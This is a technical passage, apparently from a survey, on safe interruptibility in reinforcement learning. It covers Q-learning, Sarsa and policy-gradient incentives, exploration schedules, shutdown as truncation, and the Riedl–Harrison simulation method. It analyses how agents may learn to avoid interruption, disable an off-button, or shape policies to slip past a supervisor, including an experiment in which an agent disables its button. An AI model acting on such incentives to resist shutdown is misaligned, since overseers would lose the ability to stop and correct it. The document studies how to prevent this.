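With these edges, Sarsa starts to avoid the second state once θ exceeds 0.3. No schedule for θ can prevent this in the long run, because the 2016 definition requires θ to rise to 1. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Sarsa's estimates converge to the values of the interrupted policy, so its behaviour has the same lasting shortfall as the reward-maximising agent's.

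"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa have asymptotic safe interruptibility. The proofs assume that the environment is finite, the agent can get from any state to any other, rewards are bounded, the agent never stops exploring every action, and the base policy becomes greedy in the limit. For every state and action, the learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. These are the usual conditions for convergence without interruptions, except that the agent must explore enough despite being interrupted.

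### Four objectives when actions can change

Langlois and Everitt's *modified-action Markov decision process* is a generalised model in which an override may depend on the agent's whole policy. They write P_A(a | π, s) for the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call π the virtual policy and the resulting distribution over executed actions the empirical policy.

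In an ordinary environment, several ways of stating an agent's objective lead to the same optimal policy, but they can lead to different ones when the executed action can differ from the one the agent proposed. Langlois and Everitt compare four objectives and ask whether each gives the agent a reason to work around overrides. An *adversarial state incentive* is a reason to move to states where overrides constrain the agent less, for instance by disabling an off-switch. An *adversarial policy incentive* is a reason to change the policy itself so that it doesn't trigger an override, for instance by making it look harmless to an inspector.

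| Objective | What the learner solves for | Example | Adversarial incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | The policy that collects the most reward, overrides included | Evolution strategies | State and policy |
| Bellman optimality | Q-values that assume the best next action | Q-learning | None |
| Virtual policy value | Q-values that assume the next action comes from π | Safe Sarsa | None |
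| Empirical policy value | Q-values that assume the next action comes from P_A | Sarsa | State only |

Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and select among them only by total reward, so they favor anything that raises it, including a way around the supervisor. The equations for Bellman optimality and virtual policy value do not contain P_A, which describes how actions are overridden, so they have the same solution as in an environment without overrides. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa, which they call Virtual Sarsa, converge to this solution if the agent keeps taking every action in every state. This extends the 2016 result to overrides that depend on the policy in any way.

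A Sarsa agent's value estimates for future states account for overrides, but the agent chooses its current action as if that action were certain to be carried out. It therefore avoids places where overrides happen, but does not adjust its proposed actions to get them past the supervisor.

A one-step task in which a risky action earns 1 and waiting earns 0 shows the difference. Whenever the policy gives the risky action a probability above one half, the supervisor makes the agent wait. The policy that maximises reward proposes the risky action exactly half the time, never triggers the override, and earns 0.5 on average. Once Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa have learned that the risky action is worth 1, they always propose it, are overridden, and earn nothing. Langlois and Everitt argue that such failures can be useful because they make a badly specified reward obvious to the overseer.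 Their experiments with all four kinds of learner agree with the analysis.

When overrides depend on the policy, Sarsa may have no stable solution. In Langlois and Everitt's example, the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent has three actions. The first is worth 2 and the second −2. The third earns 1 and lets the agent choose again, but if the policy is certain to choose it, the supervisor substitutes the second action. If the agent always takes the first action, the third looks better, at 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Once the agent always proposes the third action, that action is worth only 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, and the first looks better again. A policy that mixes the two is not stable either, because the third action is worth more than 2 whenever its probability is below 1. This cannot happen in a finite environment under the 2016 interruption scheme, where the decision to interrupt depends only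 on the state.

Ignoring every change to its actions can also harm an agent. A robot that uses Q-learning and records executed actions will not learn to avoid damaging its own motors if the damage only makes it execute different actions from those it proposed. Langlois and Everitt point out that the designer can choose which disturbances the agent learns about. If the system records the proposed action when a motor fails, Q-learning accounts for the failure as part of how the environment responds. The same robot can still ignore being stopped by a person if the system records the executed action in those cases. This works only for disturbances that depend on the policy's probabilities in the current state, and only if the system can tell a fault from a stop.

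The incentives in the table come from influence diagrams, graphs of what affects what in a decision problem. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) questions this method and names Langlois and Everitt's paper among those that use it. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object that one graph can represent systems with different incentives, depending on how the rules behind its variables came about. They also redraw the diagram for modified actions, because the original could suggest that the agent observes the override rule when it acts. Everitt is an author of both papers.

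The results for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa do not depend on the diagrams, because P_A does not appear in their equations. Direct calculation, also without the diagrams, shows Sarsa's state incentive in the two-state example and the policy incentive of reward maximisation in the one-step task.

### Why "off-policy" is not a reliable test

Orseau and Armstrong attribute the difference between the algorithms to Q-learning being off-policy and Sarsa being on-policy. *AI Safety Gridworlds* suggests the same explanation for its experimental results. If this explanation were right, a designer could choose any off-policy method.

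Langlois and Everitt show that the division between on-policy and off-policy learners does not predict how they respond. They classify Safe Sarsa as on-policy because it draws the next action from the agent's current policy, but it converges to the same values as Q-learning, which is off-policy. Sarsa and evolution strategies are both on-policy, but only evolution strategies have an incentive to propose actions that the supervisor will allow.

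Part of this disagreement is over what "on-policy" means. If it means learning the value of the behaviour the agent follows, Safe Sarsa becomes off-policy once overrides begin, because it learns the value of a base policy that the agent follows only some of the time. By that definition, every tabular learner in the comparison that ignores overrides is off-policy.

Interruptions can still affect an off-policy update rule. For example, an agent could store Sarsa's experiences, including the action executed next, and learn from them long after its policy has changed. It would be off-policy because it would be learning the value of a behaviour it no longer follows, but the overrides in the stored actions would still affect its targets. Two-step Q-learning has a similar flaw. A designer therefore has to check whether an override could change any term of the target when the state, the executed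 action and the table stay the same.

### The result for an idealised agent

Q-learning and Sarsa need an environment with a limited number of states that the agent can revisit. Orseau and Armstrong asked whether a far more capable agent could be safely interruptible. The natural candidate was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that plans over all computable environments, weighted by prior probability. However, without additional exploration, AIXI can fall short of optimal behaviour even in the long-run average, so it cannot meet the 2016 definition.

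They used an agent that Tor Lattimore and Hutter defined in 2011 for all *deterministic computable* environments, meaning those that a computer program could simulate and in which the same actions always produce the same results. The agent goes through a fixed list of all such environments until it finds one that fits everything it has seen. It follows the best policy for that environment until an observation rules the environment out, then moves down the list. Occasionally it acts at random for about log t steps, where t is the current time.

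Orseau and Armstrong raised the probability of starting a random stretch from 1/t to roughly 1/√t, which lets the response probability rise as θₜ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), instead of the much slower 1 − 1/log(log t). They also stopped the agent from switching models between random stretches, mainly to simplify the proof. They state in Theorem 18 that the resulting agent meets the weaker version of the 2016 definition, in which the average gap from optimal behaviour shrinks to zero.

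No observation can contradict the true environment, so the agent never moves past it on its list and must eventually settle on one model. Suppose it settles on a wrong model and keeps losing a noticeable amount of reward as a result. Some sequence of actions of fixed length τ would then expose the error. The random stretches eventually become longer than τ, and each has some chance of containing that sequence. The probability that no interruption disrupts the sequence is at least (1/log t)^τ, which shrinks slowly enough that, over unlimited time, the agent is certain to complete the sequence without interruption and discard the wrong model.

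No computer could run this agent, and the theorem covers only deterministic environments. It also assumes discounted rewards between 0 and 1, and interruptions that act only by replacing the agent's actions. The 2017 definition does not apply directly because it concerns tables of Q-values, which this agent does not have.

Orseau and Armstrong present the theorem as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down. It shows that an agent can learn very well without resisting shutdown. But this agent ignores interruptions because it is designed to plan as if every action it chooses will take place. The theorem does not apply to a capable agent that includes its own off-switch in its plans.

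### Policy-gradient methods

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, without needing a table of Q-values. They make an action more likely if good results followed it. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt report that REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, behaves differently from all the other learners they analyse, and they leave a precise account to future work.

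The REINFORCE formula itself shows two ways for interruptions to enter. In a simple version, each action has a numerical preference, and the policy converts preferences into probabilities. After the agent executes an action and collects a total discounted reward G, the preference for each action x changes by

α × G × [1 if the agent executed x, otherwise 0, minus π(x | s)]

One way interruptions affect REINFORCE's updates is through G, which includes rewards from later steps and so reflects later interruptions. In the two-state example with θ at 0.9, taking b in the first state gives a higher average G than taking a, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards. REINFORCE therefore learns to stay in the first state, as Sarsa does.

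Interruptions also distort learning in the state where they occur. Suppose the base policy stands still with probability 0.2, and overrides raise the actual frequency to 0.92. Both available actions earn a reward of 1 and end the episode, so neither is better. Without interruptions, the average change in the preference for standing still is α × (0.2 − 0.2) = 0. With them, it is α × (0.92 − 0.2) = 0.72α, and the robot gradually learns to copy its interruption policy. If both actions earned −1, it would learn to avoid standing still. Recording the action the agent proposed instead of the one it executed removes this effect, but the agent then maximises the reward it collects under interruptions, which gives it a reason to avoid them.

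Importance weighting, a standard correction, multiplies each update by the base policy's probability of the executed action divided by that action's actual probability. In this example, the weights are 0.2/0.92 ≈ 0.22 for standing still and 0.8/0.08 = 10 for moving. These weights remove the distortion on average, but the update formula contains θ, so the rule is not neutral. Occasional updates with ten times the normal weight also make learning erratic.

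Many policy-gradient systems replace G with an estimate from a *critic*, a second learner that predicts future reward. If the critic learns from what the agent actually did, interruptions affect its estimates just as they affect Sarsa's. Leaving interrupted steps out of the policy update, as Conrad and colleagues do when training their drones, does not stop interruptions from influencing the policy if the critic still learns from those steps.

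For a small problem, a designer could instead train the critic with Safe Sarsa and raise the probability of actions that its table rates above the policy's average. With fixed learning rates, each change would depend only on the state, the current policy and the critic's table. This would satisfy the extended form of the update condition, which covers every quantity that the policy depends on. However, none of the convergence theorems above applies to this design.

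## Balancing exploration against reliable stopping

A neutral update rule satisfies the update condition, but an agent learns nothing about an action it never takes. If operators always interrupt it in the same place and it always obeys, it will only ever follow its interruption policy there. Both definitions therefore require only that the response probability θ converge to 1 in the limit.

### What an agent misses if it always obeys

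Suppose a Q-learning robot works in a room with a doorway. Staff interrupt it whenever it reaches the doorway, and its interruption policy is to turn back. If θ is 1, the robot never goes through, so its Q-table keeps the initial value for that action. If that value is 0 and there is better work beyond the door, the robot never learns that going through has a higher value.

An initial value that is too high makes the robot seek out interruptions. Suppose the value is 10, the discount factor is 0.9, and the most the robot could earn by staying in the room is 5. Q-learning then values the last step to the doorway at 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot walks there and the staff turn it back. This keeps happening because no experience can correct the 10.

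If the response probability θ stayed at 0.9, the agent would explore enough but would ignore one signal in ten forever. θ therefore has to rise, and the problem is how fast it can rise without preventing the agent from learning.

### Two families of schedules

Let ε be the agent's exploration rate, the probability that it acts at random. The hardest action for it to try is one that neither its Q-values nor its interruption policy favour, in a state where operators always press the button. To take that action, the agent has to ignore the signal, explore, and pick the action from the k available:

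P(action) = (1 − θ) × ε / k

Both 1 − θ and ε have to shrink to zero, the first so that operators gain control and the second so that the base policy becomes greedy. The Borel–Cantelli lemmas, two standard results in probability, determine how fast they can shrink. The agent is certain to take an action infinitely often in a state if its probabilities of taking that action on successive visits, each conditional on what happened before, add up to infinity. If the sum is finite, it takes the action only finitely many times.

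Orseau and Armstrong give two schedules that work for a single agent. In both, the designer chooses the constants c and c′, each greater than 0 and at most 1.

One schedule depends on n, the number of times the agent has visited the current state:

ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n

The probability of taking the neglected action on visit n is then cc′/(kn). The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent keeps trying every action in any state it keeps visiting. If it can get from any state to any other, it also returns to every state infinitely often.

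The other schedule depends on t, the total number of steps so far, and is the same in every state:

ε = c/ln t and θ = 1 − c′/ln t

Here ln is the natural logarithm. (The formulas give valid probabilities for any allowed c and c′ from t = 3 onwards.) Because t goes up even when the agent is somewhere else, the proof also has to show that the agent keeps returning to each state. Let M be the largest expected number of steps between any two states by the best route. An agent that followed the best route would arrive within 2M steps at least half the time. To follow it by chance while operators press the button constantly, the agent has to ignore the signal, explore and pick the right action up to 2M times in a row, and then once more for the neglected action. If T is the time at the end of this stretch, the probability is at least

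½ × [cc′ / (k ln² T)]^(2M+1)

The exponent is fixed, and any fixed power of ln T grows more slowly than T, so these probabilities add up to infinity. Orseau and Armstrong's own bound leaves out k for the steps of the journey, but that changes only a constant.

The guarantee is extremely weak over any realistic period. With four actions, M = 5 and both constants set to 1, the lower bound on the probability of even completing the journey at step one million is about 1 in 10²⁹.

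### A faster schedule for agents that keep exploring

Åslund and colleagues showed in 2018 that θ can rise much faster, as 1 − c′/n, if the exploration rate levels off above zero. The probability of taking a neglected action is then proportional to 1/n, which still provides enough exploration.

They had a separate reason to want permanent exploration. They studied agents whose observations an adversary can falsify, in environments where operators cannot interrupt every state. A greedy agent that mistakes one state for another may get stuck where nobody can interrupt it, and occasional random actions give it a chance to leave.

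The theorem requires only that no action ever have a probability of exactly 0 or 1, but the argument for it needs the probabilities to stay above some positive minimum. If ε shrinks as 1/√n while 1 − θ shrinks as 1/n, their product shrinks as 1/n^1.5, and the sum of these products is finite. Under the faster schedule, the base policy never becomes fully greedy, so it generally falls short of the 2016 standard, although a Q-learner that uses it can still have dynamic safe interruptibility.

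### How many signals the agent ignores

The table gives the share of stop signals that the agent obeys under each schedule when c′ is 1.

| Schedule for θ | What the columns count | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 1/ln t | All steps so far | 86% | 93% | 95% |
| 1 − 1/√n | Visits to the current state | 96.8% | 99.9% | 99.997% |
| 1 − 1/n, with permanent exploration | Visits to the current state | 99.9% | 99.9999% | 99.9999999% |

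The logarithmic schedule would need about 2.7 × 10⁴³ steps to reach a 99% chance of obeying a signal. If operators held the button down for the first million steps, the agent would ignore about 78,600 signals under this schedule. Over a million visits to one state, it would ignore about 2,000 signals under the square-root schedule and about 14 under the fastest one.

A designer can reduce these numbers by choosing a smaller c′, since the proofs hold for any positive value. With c′ = 0.1, the logarithmic schedule gives 98.6% at step 1,000 and 99.3% at step one million. But exploration slows in proportion. Under the square-root schedule with four actions and both constants at 1, the agent tries a neglected action an average of 3.6 times in a million visits. With c′ = 0.1, the average falls to 0.36, so the agent will probably never have tried the action.

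Schedules based on visits also make the agent least likely to obey a stop signal in the states it has visited least. On the first visit to a state, θ is 1 − c′, which is 0 when c′ is 1. With that setting, even after years of training, the agent would ignore a stop signal on its first visit to a new state. The logarithmic schedule avoids this problem because it treats new and familiar states alike.

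The length of a stop also matters, because Orseau and Armstrong have the agent decide separately at each step whether to obey. At step 1,000 of the logarithmic schedule, an agent ignores three signals in a row only 0.3% of the time, so an operator who keeps pressing the button will soon get a response. Keeping the agent stopped is harder. At step one million, a robot that takes ten steps a second will ignore about seven signals during a ten-second stop and follow its own policy each time. Deciding once per press would prevent these lapses, but an operator who never released the button could then end exploration permanently.

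### The schedule for several agents

When m agents learn together, the hardest joint action requires all of them to ignore their signals and explore at the same step. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Can AIs Learn to Avoid Human Interruption?*, an earlier version of their conference paper, adapt both of the 2016 schedules to this case. Their Theorem 1 replaces the square root with an m-th root:

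ε = c/n^(1/m), and in the proof, θ = 1 − c′/n^(1/m)

The proof says that the probability of the hardest joint action is at least a constant divided by n. Multiplying out the terms gives a different result. If there are |A| joint actions,

(1 − θ)ᵐ × εᵐ / |A| = (c′ᵐ/n) × (cᵐ/n) / |A| = (cc′)ᵐ / (|A| n²)

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite, about 1.64, so in the worst case the agents try this joint action only a finite number of times.

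The error is easiest to see with one agent, where the formulas become ε = c/n and θ = 1 − c′/n instead of the 2016 versions with √n. Suppose a robot can move or stand still, its interruption button is always pressed, and standing still is both its interruption policy and the action it rates higher. If c = c′ = 1, it moves on visit n with probability 1/(2n²). Over an unlimited lifetime, it moves 0.82 times on average and has a 36% chance of never moving.

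The conference version, published in December 2017, still has the m-th roots and gives the same θ as an example of an admissible sequence. None of the three published reviews mentions the problem. When Åslund and colleagues returned to the single-agent case in 2018, they used √n.

Much of the theorem still holds. The logarithmic schedule works for any number of agents, because adding agents only raises the fixed power of the logarithm. The theorem is also right that ε = c/n^(1/m) is compatible with interruptions, provided θ rises more slowly than in the example. The choice θ = 1 − c′/(ln n)^(1/m) works, because the sum of 1/(n ln n) is infinite. The paper's later theorems require only that a compatible schedule exist, so the error does not affect them.

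A more practical repair is to use 2m-th roots for both ε and 1 − θ. The probability is then (cc′)ᵐ/(|A| n), as intended in the proof, and for one agent the formulas match those published in 2016. Both repairs follow from the algebra and are not published corrections.

Under the corrected schedule, agents in larger groups obey fewer interruption signals. With c′ = 1, after a million visits to a state, a single agent obeys 99.9% of signals there, each agent in a pair obeys 96.8%, and each agent in a group of ten obeys half. Under the logarithmic schedule, agents obey 93% of signals at step one million, regardless of group size.

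### How often the worst case arises

El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that these schedules are very slow. They say the schedules cover the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and that faster ones may be used in practice. One reviewer asked for experiments to show how much better an agent could do, but the published paper contains none.

Both definitions support the reply, because they let the designer choose θ after fixing the rule for when interruptions start. Suppose operators randomly leave the button up on at least a tenth of the visits to each state. A single agent then takes each action with probability at least 0.1 × ε/k, however obedient it is, so θ can rise to 1 as fast as the designer likes. This works only if the agent's table uses the same entries for a place whether the button is up or down. If the table has separate entries for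 the two, as in Åslund and colleagues' version, the agent still has to explore the states where the button is down.

However, operators who care about safety stop a robot every time it approaches the stairs rather than at random, so the worst case is normal where stopping matters most.

In the earlier version of their 2017 paper, El Mhamdi and colleagues also propose making exploration more efficient by exploring for several steps in a row. In the ten-step journey example, the agent would then have to start exploring only once instead of ten times, which raises the bound from about 1 in 10²⁹ to about 1 in 10¹⁹, but it would still have to ignore ten signals. In the conference version, they suggest learning more from stored experience, which helps an agent make better use of a rare attempt but gives it no information about an action it has never tried.

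### When operators cannot accept an ignored stop

If ignoring a single stop signal could kill someone, a designer can let the agent explore in a simulator and set θ to 1 before it enters the real world. Orseau and Armstrong note that it is easy to make an agent safely interruptible once it has finished learning, but difficult if it keeps learning. An agent trained in a simulator can keep learning with θ = 1, and a neutral update rule will still protect each update from the effect of interruptions. But if the simulator is wrong about what lies beyond a place where operators always stop the agent, the agent will never discover the mistake.

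The designer can also set θ to 1 only in the most dangerous states and use a rising schedule elsewhere. The agent then fails the exploration condition in those states and may never reach the states beyond them. If the designer already knows that an action is never worth taking in some state, such as driving down the stairs, it is simpler to remove it from the agent's options there. The robot then can't drive down the stairs even when a stop is ignored, and it only has to explore the remaining actions.

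Åslund and colleagues propose a less drastic version for agents that keep exploring. The agent ranks its actions by Q-value, and the probability of choosing the lowest-ranked ones approaches zero. The designer has to know the largest number of unsafe actions in any state, and those actions must lead to very low rewards. Their theorem still requires the agent to take every action infinitely often, so accidents can continue forever at ever longer intervals. Safety is guaranteed only in the limit, which gives little protection to people near a robot while it is learning.

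A designer can also accept that the agent will never learn the values of some actions. If a Q-learner obeys every signal but explores everything else, its other values converge to what would be correct if its initial guesses about the untried actions were true. Those guesses should therefore be low. In the doorway example, an initial value of 0 keeps the robot working in the room, whereas a value of 10 sends it back to the door repeatedly.

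The exploration condition concerns only the long run, so an agent could obey every stop signal for its first billion steps and still meet the condition by following one of the valid schedules afterwards. If its owner retired it before those billion steps were over, it would never have ignored a stop, but it might never have learned what was behind the door.

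## Handling a shutdown that cuts an episode short

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume that an interruption replaces the agent's action and that the episode then continues, but a real shutdown often ends the episode. For example, someone might switch a robot off, carry it back to its dock and later start a new run. The record of the old run is then incomplete, and the designer has to decide what the agent should learn from its last step.

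Handling a shutdown depends on distinguishing *termination*, when an episode ends because the task is over, from *truncation*, when something outside the task cuts it off. An operator who shuts down a robot ten metres from a cliff edge truncates its episode, which would have terminated if the robot had driven off the cliff. After a truncation, the designer can score the stop as though the task had ended there, estimate the reward the agent would have collected, delete the whole episode, or let the agent finish it in a simulation.

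### What a 10% chance of shutdown does to the estimate

Suppose a robot earns 1 per step at a task that never ends, and the discount factor is 0.9. Without shutdowns, the task is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Now suppose operators shut the robot down after a random 10% of its steps, and the software records each shutdown as the end of the task. The value V then satisfies

V = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × V + 0.1 × 0)

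which gives V = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26. If the robot could do a duller job that pays 0.7 per step and that nobody ever interrupts, that job would be worth 7, and the robot would switch to it. Any chance of shutdown above about 4.8% per step is enough to cause the switch.

If the software instead estimates the missing future rewards, the target for the last step is 1 + 0.9 × V, the same as without the shutdown. The equation becomes V = 1 + 0.9 × V, so the value returns to 10 and the robot keeps its original job.

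Neither definition of safe interruptibility covers a shutdown that ends the episode, but the update condition is easy to extend to this case. Suppose operators press the button after 10% of steps and the software treats each shutdown as the end of the task. The task's value is then 6.90 if the robot obeys half the time and 5.26 if it always obeys. This violates the update condition because the value depends on θ, the probability that the robot obeys. If the software instead includes an estimate of the reward the robot would have earned after the shutdown, the value is 10 in both cases.

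The bias reverses when rewards are negative. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that loses 1 on every step of an endless task faces a discounted total of −10. If a shutdown counts as the end of the episode, the robot avoids the remaining losses, so it would learn to go where operators are likely to switch it off.

### Estimating the missing future

Most training set-ups already contain one kind of truncation, the time limit. Engineers stop a simulated robot after a fixed number of steps and restart it elsewhere so that it sees more of its environment. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, call it a common mistake to treat such a stop as the end of the task. They give this rule for the target after a step with reward r and next state s′:

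- r, if the environment ended the task
- r + γ × (estimated value of s′), in every other case, including a timeout

Using one estimate to update another is called *bootstrapping*. Pardo and colleagues state that the rule is valid for any early ending that the environment did not cause, so it also covers an operator's shutdown. Q-learning estimates the value of s′ as the highest Q-value there, which is the target it already uses when an override is about to happen in s′, so applying the rule in effect means handling the shutdown as one more override.

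*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* tested bootstrapping at timeouts, which means counting the estimated value of future rewards when an episode is cut off. One test used a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20, where each move gave a reward of −1 and every episode stopped after three steps. A Q-learner that treated timeouts as true endings always headed for the nearest goal. With bootstrapping, it learned to head for the goal worth 50, which is the best policy when time is unlimited. Another test trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in episodes of only 200 steps. With bootstrapping, Hopper learned to hop well enough to keep going for at least a million steps.

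The rule also protects agents that learn from stored experience. How often an agent runs out of time depends on how it behaves, so records in which timeouts are treated as endings go out of date as the agent improves. In another grid, Pardo and colleagues found that a larger store of experience badly hurt a Q-learner that treated timeouts as endings, but store size made almost no difference with bootstrapping. With shutdowns, records can also go out of date because operators may change their habits.

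*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits, but not at true endings, as standard practice for off-policy learners. To teach agents to respect safety constraints, the paper's method deliberately treats each violation as a partial ending by multiplying the agent's discount factor by a number below 1. In the example above, treating a 10% chance of shutdown as termination has the same effect, lowering the effective discount factor from 0.9 to 0.81. A designer who counts shutdowns as endings is therefore, probably by accident, using a method for teaching avoidance.

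For bootstrapping, the software must record the place where the robot stopped as the next state. If it stores the dock where the next run begins, the robot learns that its last action moved it to the dock. The software must also record why the episode ended. If a robot falls down the stairs and staff then switch it off, the fall ended the task, and bootstrapping would hide how much reward the robot lost by falling.

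Bootstrapping also needs a reliable estimate for s′, as Pardo and colleagues point out. With a time limit, the agent can usually learn one, because it passes through the same state in other episodes and sees what follows. But if operators shut a robot down every time it reaches a doorway, as in the earlier example, its estimate there keeps its initial value. If that value is 0, the target r + γ × 0 is the same as for a termination, so bootstrapping makes no difference. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from varied states, which for the robot would mean starting some runs beyond the doorway, if the operators can allow it.

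Some time limits are part of the task. Pardo and colleagues argue that in such cases the episode really ends when time runs out, and the agent should be able to see how much time is left. When they gave a Hopper agent 300 steps to travel as far as possible and let it see the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. That is the best policy if nothing after step 300 matters, but it would be a bad habit in a robot that staff switch off at 2 a.m. and restart in the morning. Bootstrapping at 2 a.m. removes the reason to lunge at the end. But it doesn't teach the robot to leave its work in good order, because it values the state at 2 a.m. as if the robot would keep working through the night.

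### When deleting the episode is safe

Deleting every episode that contains a shutdown keeps information about the shutdown from reaching the learner. But in the endless task above, every episode eventually contains a shutdown, so deletion would leave the robot with no data.

In tasks that end by themselves, interruptions can bias learning by selecting which outcomes the agent learns from. In the earlier example, operators interrupt the agent whenever action a turns out badly. Deleting those episodes raises the estimate for a from 0.30 to 0.60, above the 0.45 for the better action b.

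This can happen even if operators miss some of the bad outcomes. Suppose action a has two equally likely outcomes, a good one with reward 2/3 and a bad one with reward 0. If operators interrupt a fraction q of the bad outcomes, the average reward for a in the remaining data is (2/3)/(2 − q), which exceeds the estimate for b once q is above 2/3. At q = 0.9, the estimate for a is about 0.61.

The general condition comes from writing out the average target in the episodes that survive:

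average = Σ target × P(r, s′ | s, a) × P(kept | s, a, r, s′) / P(kept | s, a)

The sum runs over every reward and next state that could follow action a in state s. If the chance of keeping the episode is the same whatever followed the action, the last two factors cancel, and deleting episodes wastes data but causes no bias. This condition holds if the operator tosses a coin before each run to decide whether to interrupt it.

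If interrupted episodes are discarded, stopping the robot at random moments still biases its learning, because long episodes are more likely to contain a stop. With a 10% chance of a stop at each step, a five-step episode finishes 59% of the time and a twenty-step episode 12% of the time. If an action leads equally often to a five-step route and a twenty-step route, 83% of the completed episodes will have taken the short one. Actions that risk a long delay then look better than they are, even though the operators timed the stops without regard to what the robot was doing.

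Weighting each surviving episode by the inverse of its chance of survival can correct the bias if the designer knows that chance. At q = 0.9, each surviving bad outcome counts ten times, which makes learning erratic. At q = 1, weighting can't correct the bias because no bad outcomes survive.

For Q-learning, it is simpler to keep every step up to the shutdown and bootstrap at the last one. The data then include the step into the bad state and reflect the correct probability of reaching it. El Mhamdi and colleagues delete individual interrupted steps rather than whole episodes, for reasons that arise only when several agents learn together.

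### Continuing the episode in a simulation

Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, propose that the robot should never experience the stop. When an operator presses the button, software inside the robot replaces its sensor input with input from a virtual copy of the world and sends its motor commands to a virtual body. The physical robot halts, and the operator can steer it out of danger by remote control. Meanwhile, the agent keeps working, earning reward and learning in the simulation.

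When control returns to the agent, the physical robot may be far from its work, and the agent would lose reward while the robot travelled back. Riedl and Harrison therefore return control in two phases. First, a copy of the agent with a frozen policy controls the physical robot while the original keeps learning in the simulation. Then, once the robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward the agent has ever received, the software deletes the copy and reconnects the original to the real world.

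An experiment tested this with a Q-learner on a grid. The agent earned 10 points for each step in a work cell and lost 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated human walked a fixed route and pressed a button on the way. Each press put the agent under remote control, which moved it in a random direction. The agent could go to the button and disable it. Training lasted 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps, with 50 presses per trial.

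| Set-up | Total reward in a trial | Did the agent disable the button? |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training, ordinary button | 9,945 | Yes |
| Simulation with two-phase handback | 9,967 | No |
| Simulation with immediate handback | 9,758 | No |

An agent scores 11 points less for each step outside the work cell than for a step inside it, so we can work out from its score how many steps it spent outside. The uninterrupted agent spent 3 steps outside. The agent that disabled the button spent 5, giving up 2 steps of work to avoid hundreds of steps of remote control and travel.

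The score of 9,967 for the two-phase handback includes simulated reward. The physical robot spent 263 steps under remote control or on its way back, and these would have lowered the score by about 2,900 points if the agent had experienced them. The owner still loses the work the robot would have done during those steps, and the method only keeps that loss out of the agent's learning.

The immediate handback is less safe than it appears in the table. The agent using it scored 187 points less than the agent that disabled the button, so disabling the button would have raised its score, but it failed to discover this in 10,000 trials. When Riedl and Harrison moved the button and removed the penalty for being outside the work cell, the agent with immediate handback disabled the button every time, while the agent with two-phase handback did not.

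Riedl and Harrison offer no proof that the method always works. The simulation has to match reality closely, because the agent may learn to avoid the button if its task is harder in the simulation, or to seek it if the task is easier. The frozen copy must already know how to get back to work, so the method suits rare interruptions late in training. In the test, only one cell gave a positive reward. In a task where the agent had received its highest reward through rare luck, the frozen copy might have to control the robot for a very long time before the handback could finish. The method also fails if the agent can inspect or change the software that redirects its sensors.

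### Why switching off learning is not enough

Riedl and Harrison argue that suspending learning while the robot is off can amount to ending the trial early. The agent still learns from uninterrupted trials, which run longer and yield more reward. If it locks a door by chance and nobody reaches the off button, that trial yields more reward, and the agent becomes more likely to lock the door again, even if it has no information about the button.

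They also considered giving the agent extra reward to make up for the time it loses. Too little would leave its decision unchanged and too much would distort it, and they thought the exact amount would be hard to compute. In the shutdown example, the right amount is the discounted value of the future the agent loses, 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is what bootstrapping adds. Any learner that keeps value estimates already has an approximation of this number.

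For a Q-learner, whether a suspension works depends on how the software handles the steps at its start and end. If the software bootstraps from the state at the moment of the stop and discards the jump to the place where the robot resumes, the loss never reaches the earlier values. If it records that jump as the result of the robot's last action, the loss spreads backward from there, even though learning was off throughout the stop. The same jump caused the problem with immediate handback. Discarding it would probably have protected this simple Q-learner without any simulation, although Riedl and Harrison did not test that.

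Their agent learned to disable an ordinary button, most likely because the data attributed the remote-controlled movement to actions the agent had chosen. The same error made the one-state robot undervalue moving. If that is the cause, the result doesn't contradict Orseau and Armstrong's proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible, because the proof requires the agent to record the executed action at every step. Had the software recorded each remote-controlled move as the agent's own executed action, Q-learning should not have learned to disable the button.

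### Outputs that reach a length limit

Language-model developers face a similar choice many times in every training run. A language model writes text one token, or word fragment, at a time. During reinforcement learning, it writes answers to problems, a program checks them, and the update makes rewarded answers more likely. Each answer is an episode. Developers cap each answer's length to save computation, so some answers stop before reaching a conclusion.

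*DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, builds on GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and measures how far each answer's reward lies above or below the group's average. GRPO keeps no value estimates, so it cannot bootstrap from the point where an answer stopped. Developers can still score the cut-off answer as a failure, leave it out, or let the model finish it later.

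Scoring a cut-off answer as a failure teaches the model to write less. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of the answers hit the 3,072-token limit at the start of training, but that share fell quickly as the model adapted. Answers that hit the limit could earn almost no reward, even when their reasoning was sound. *DAPO* describes such penalties as noise, because they can punish good reasoning for being long.

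*DAPO*'s alternative, *overlong filtering*, removes cut-off answers from the update. This raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 30 to 36. *DAPO* also introduces a gentler penalty that begins before the limit. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens are not penalized, and the penalty then grows steadily to a full point at 20,480. With filtering and one other change already in place, adding this penalty raised the score from 38 to 41.

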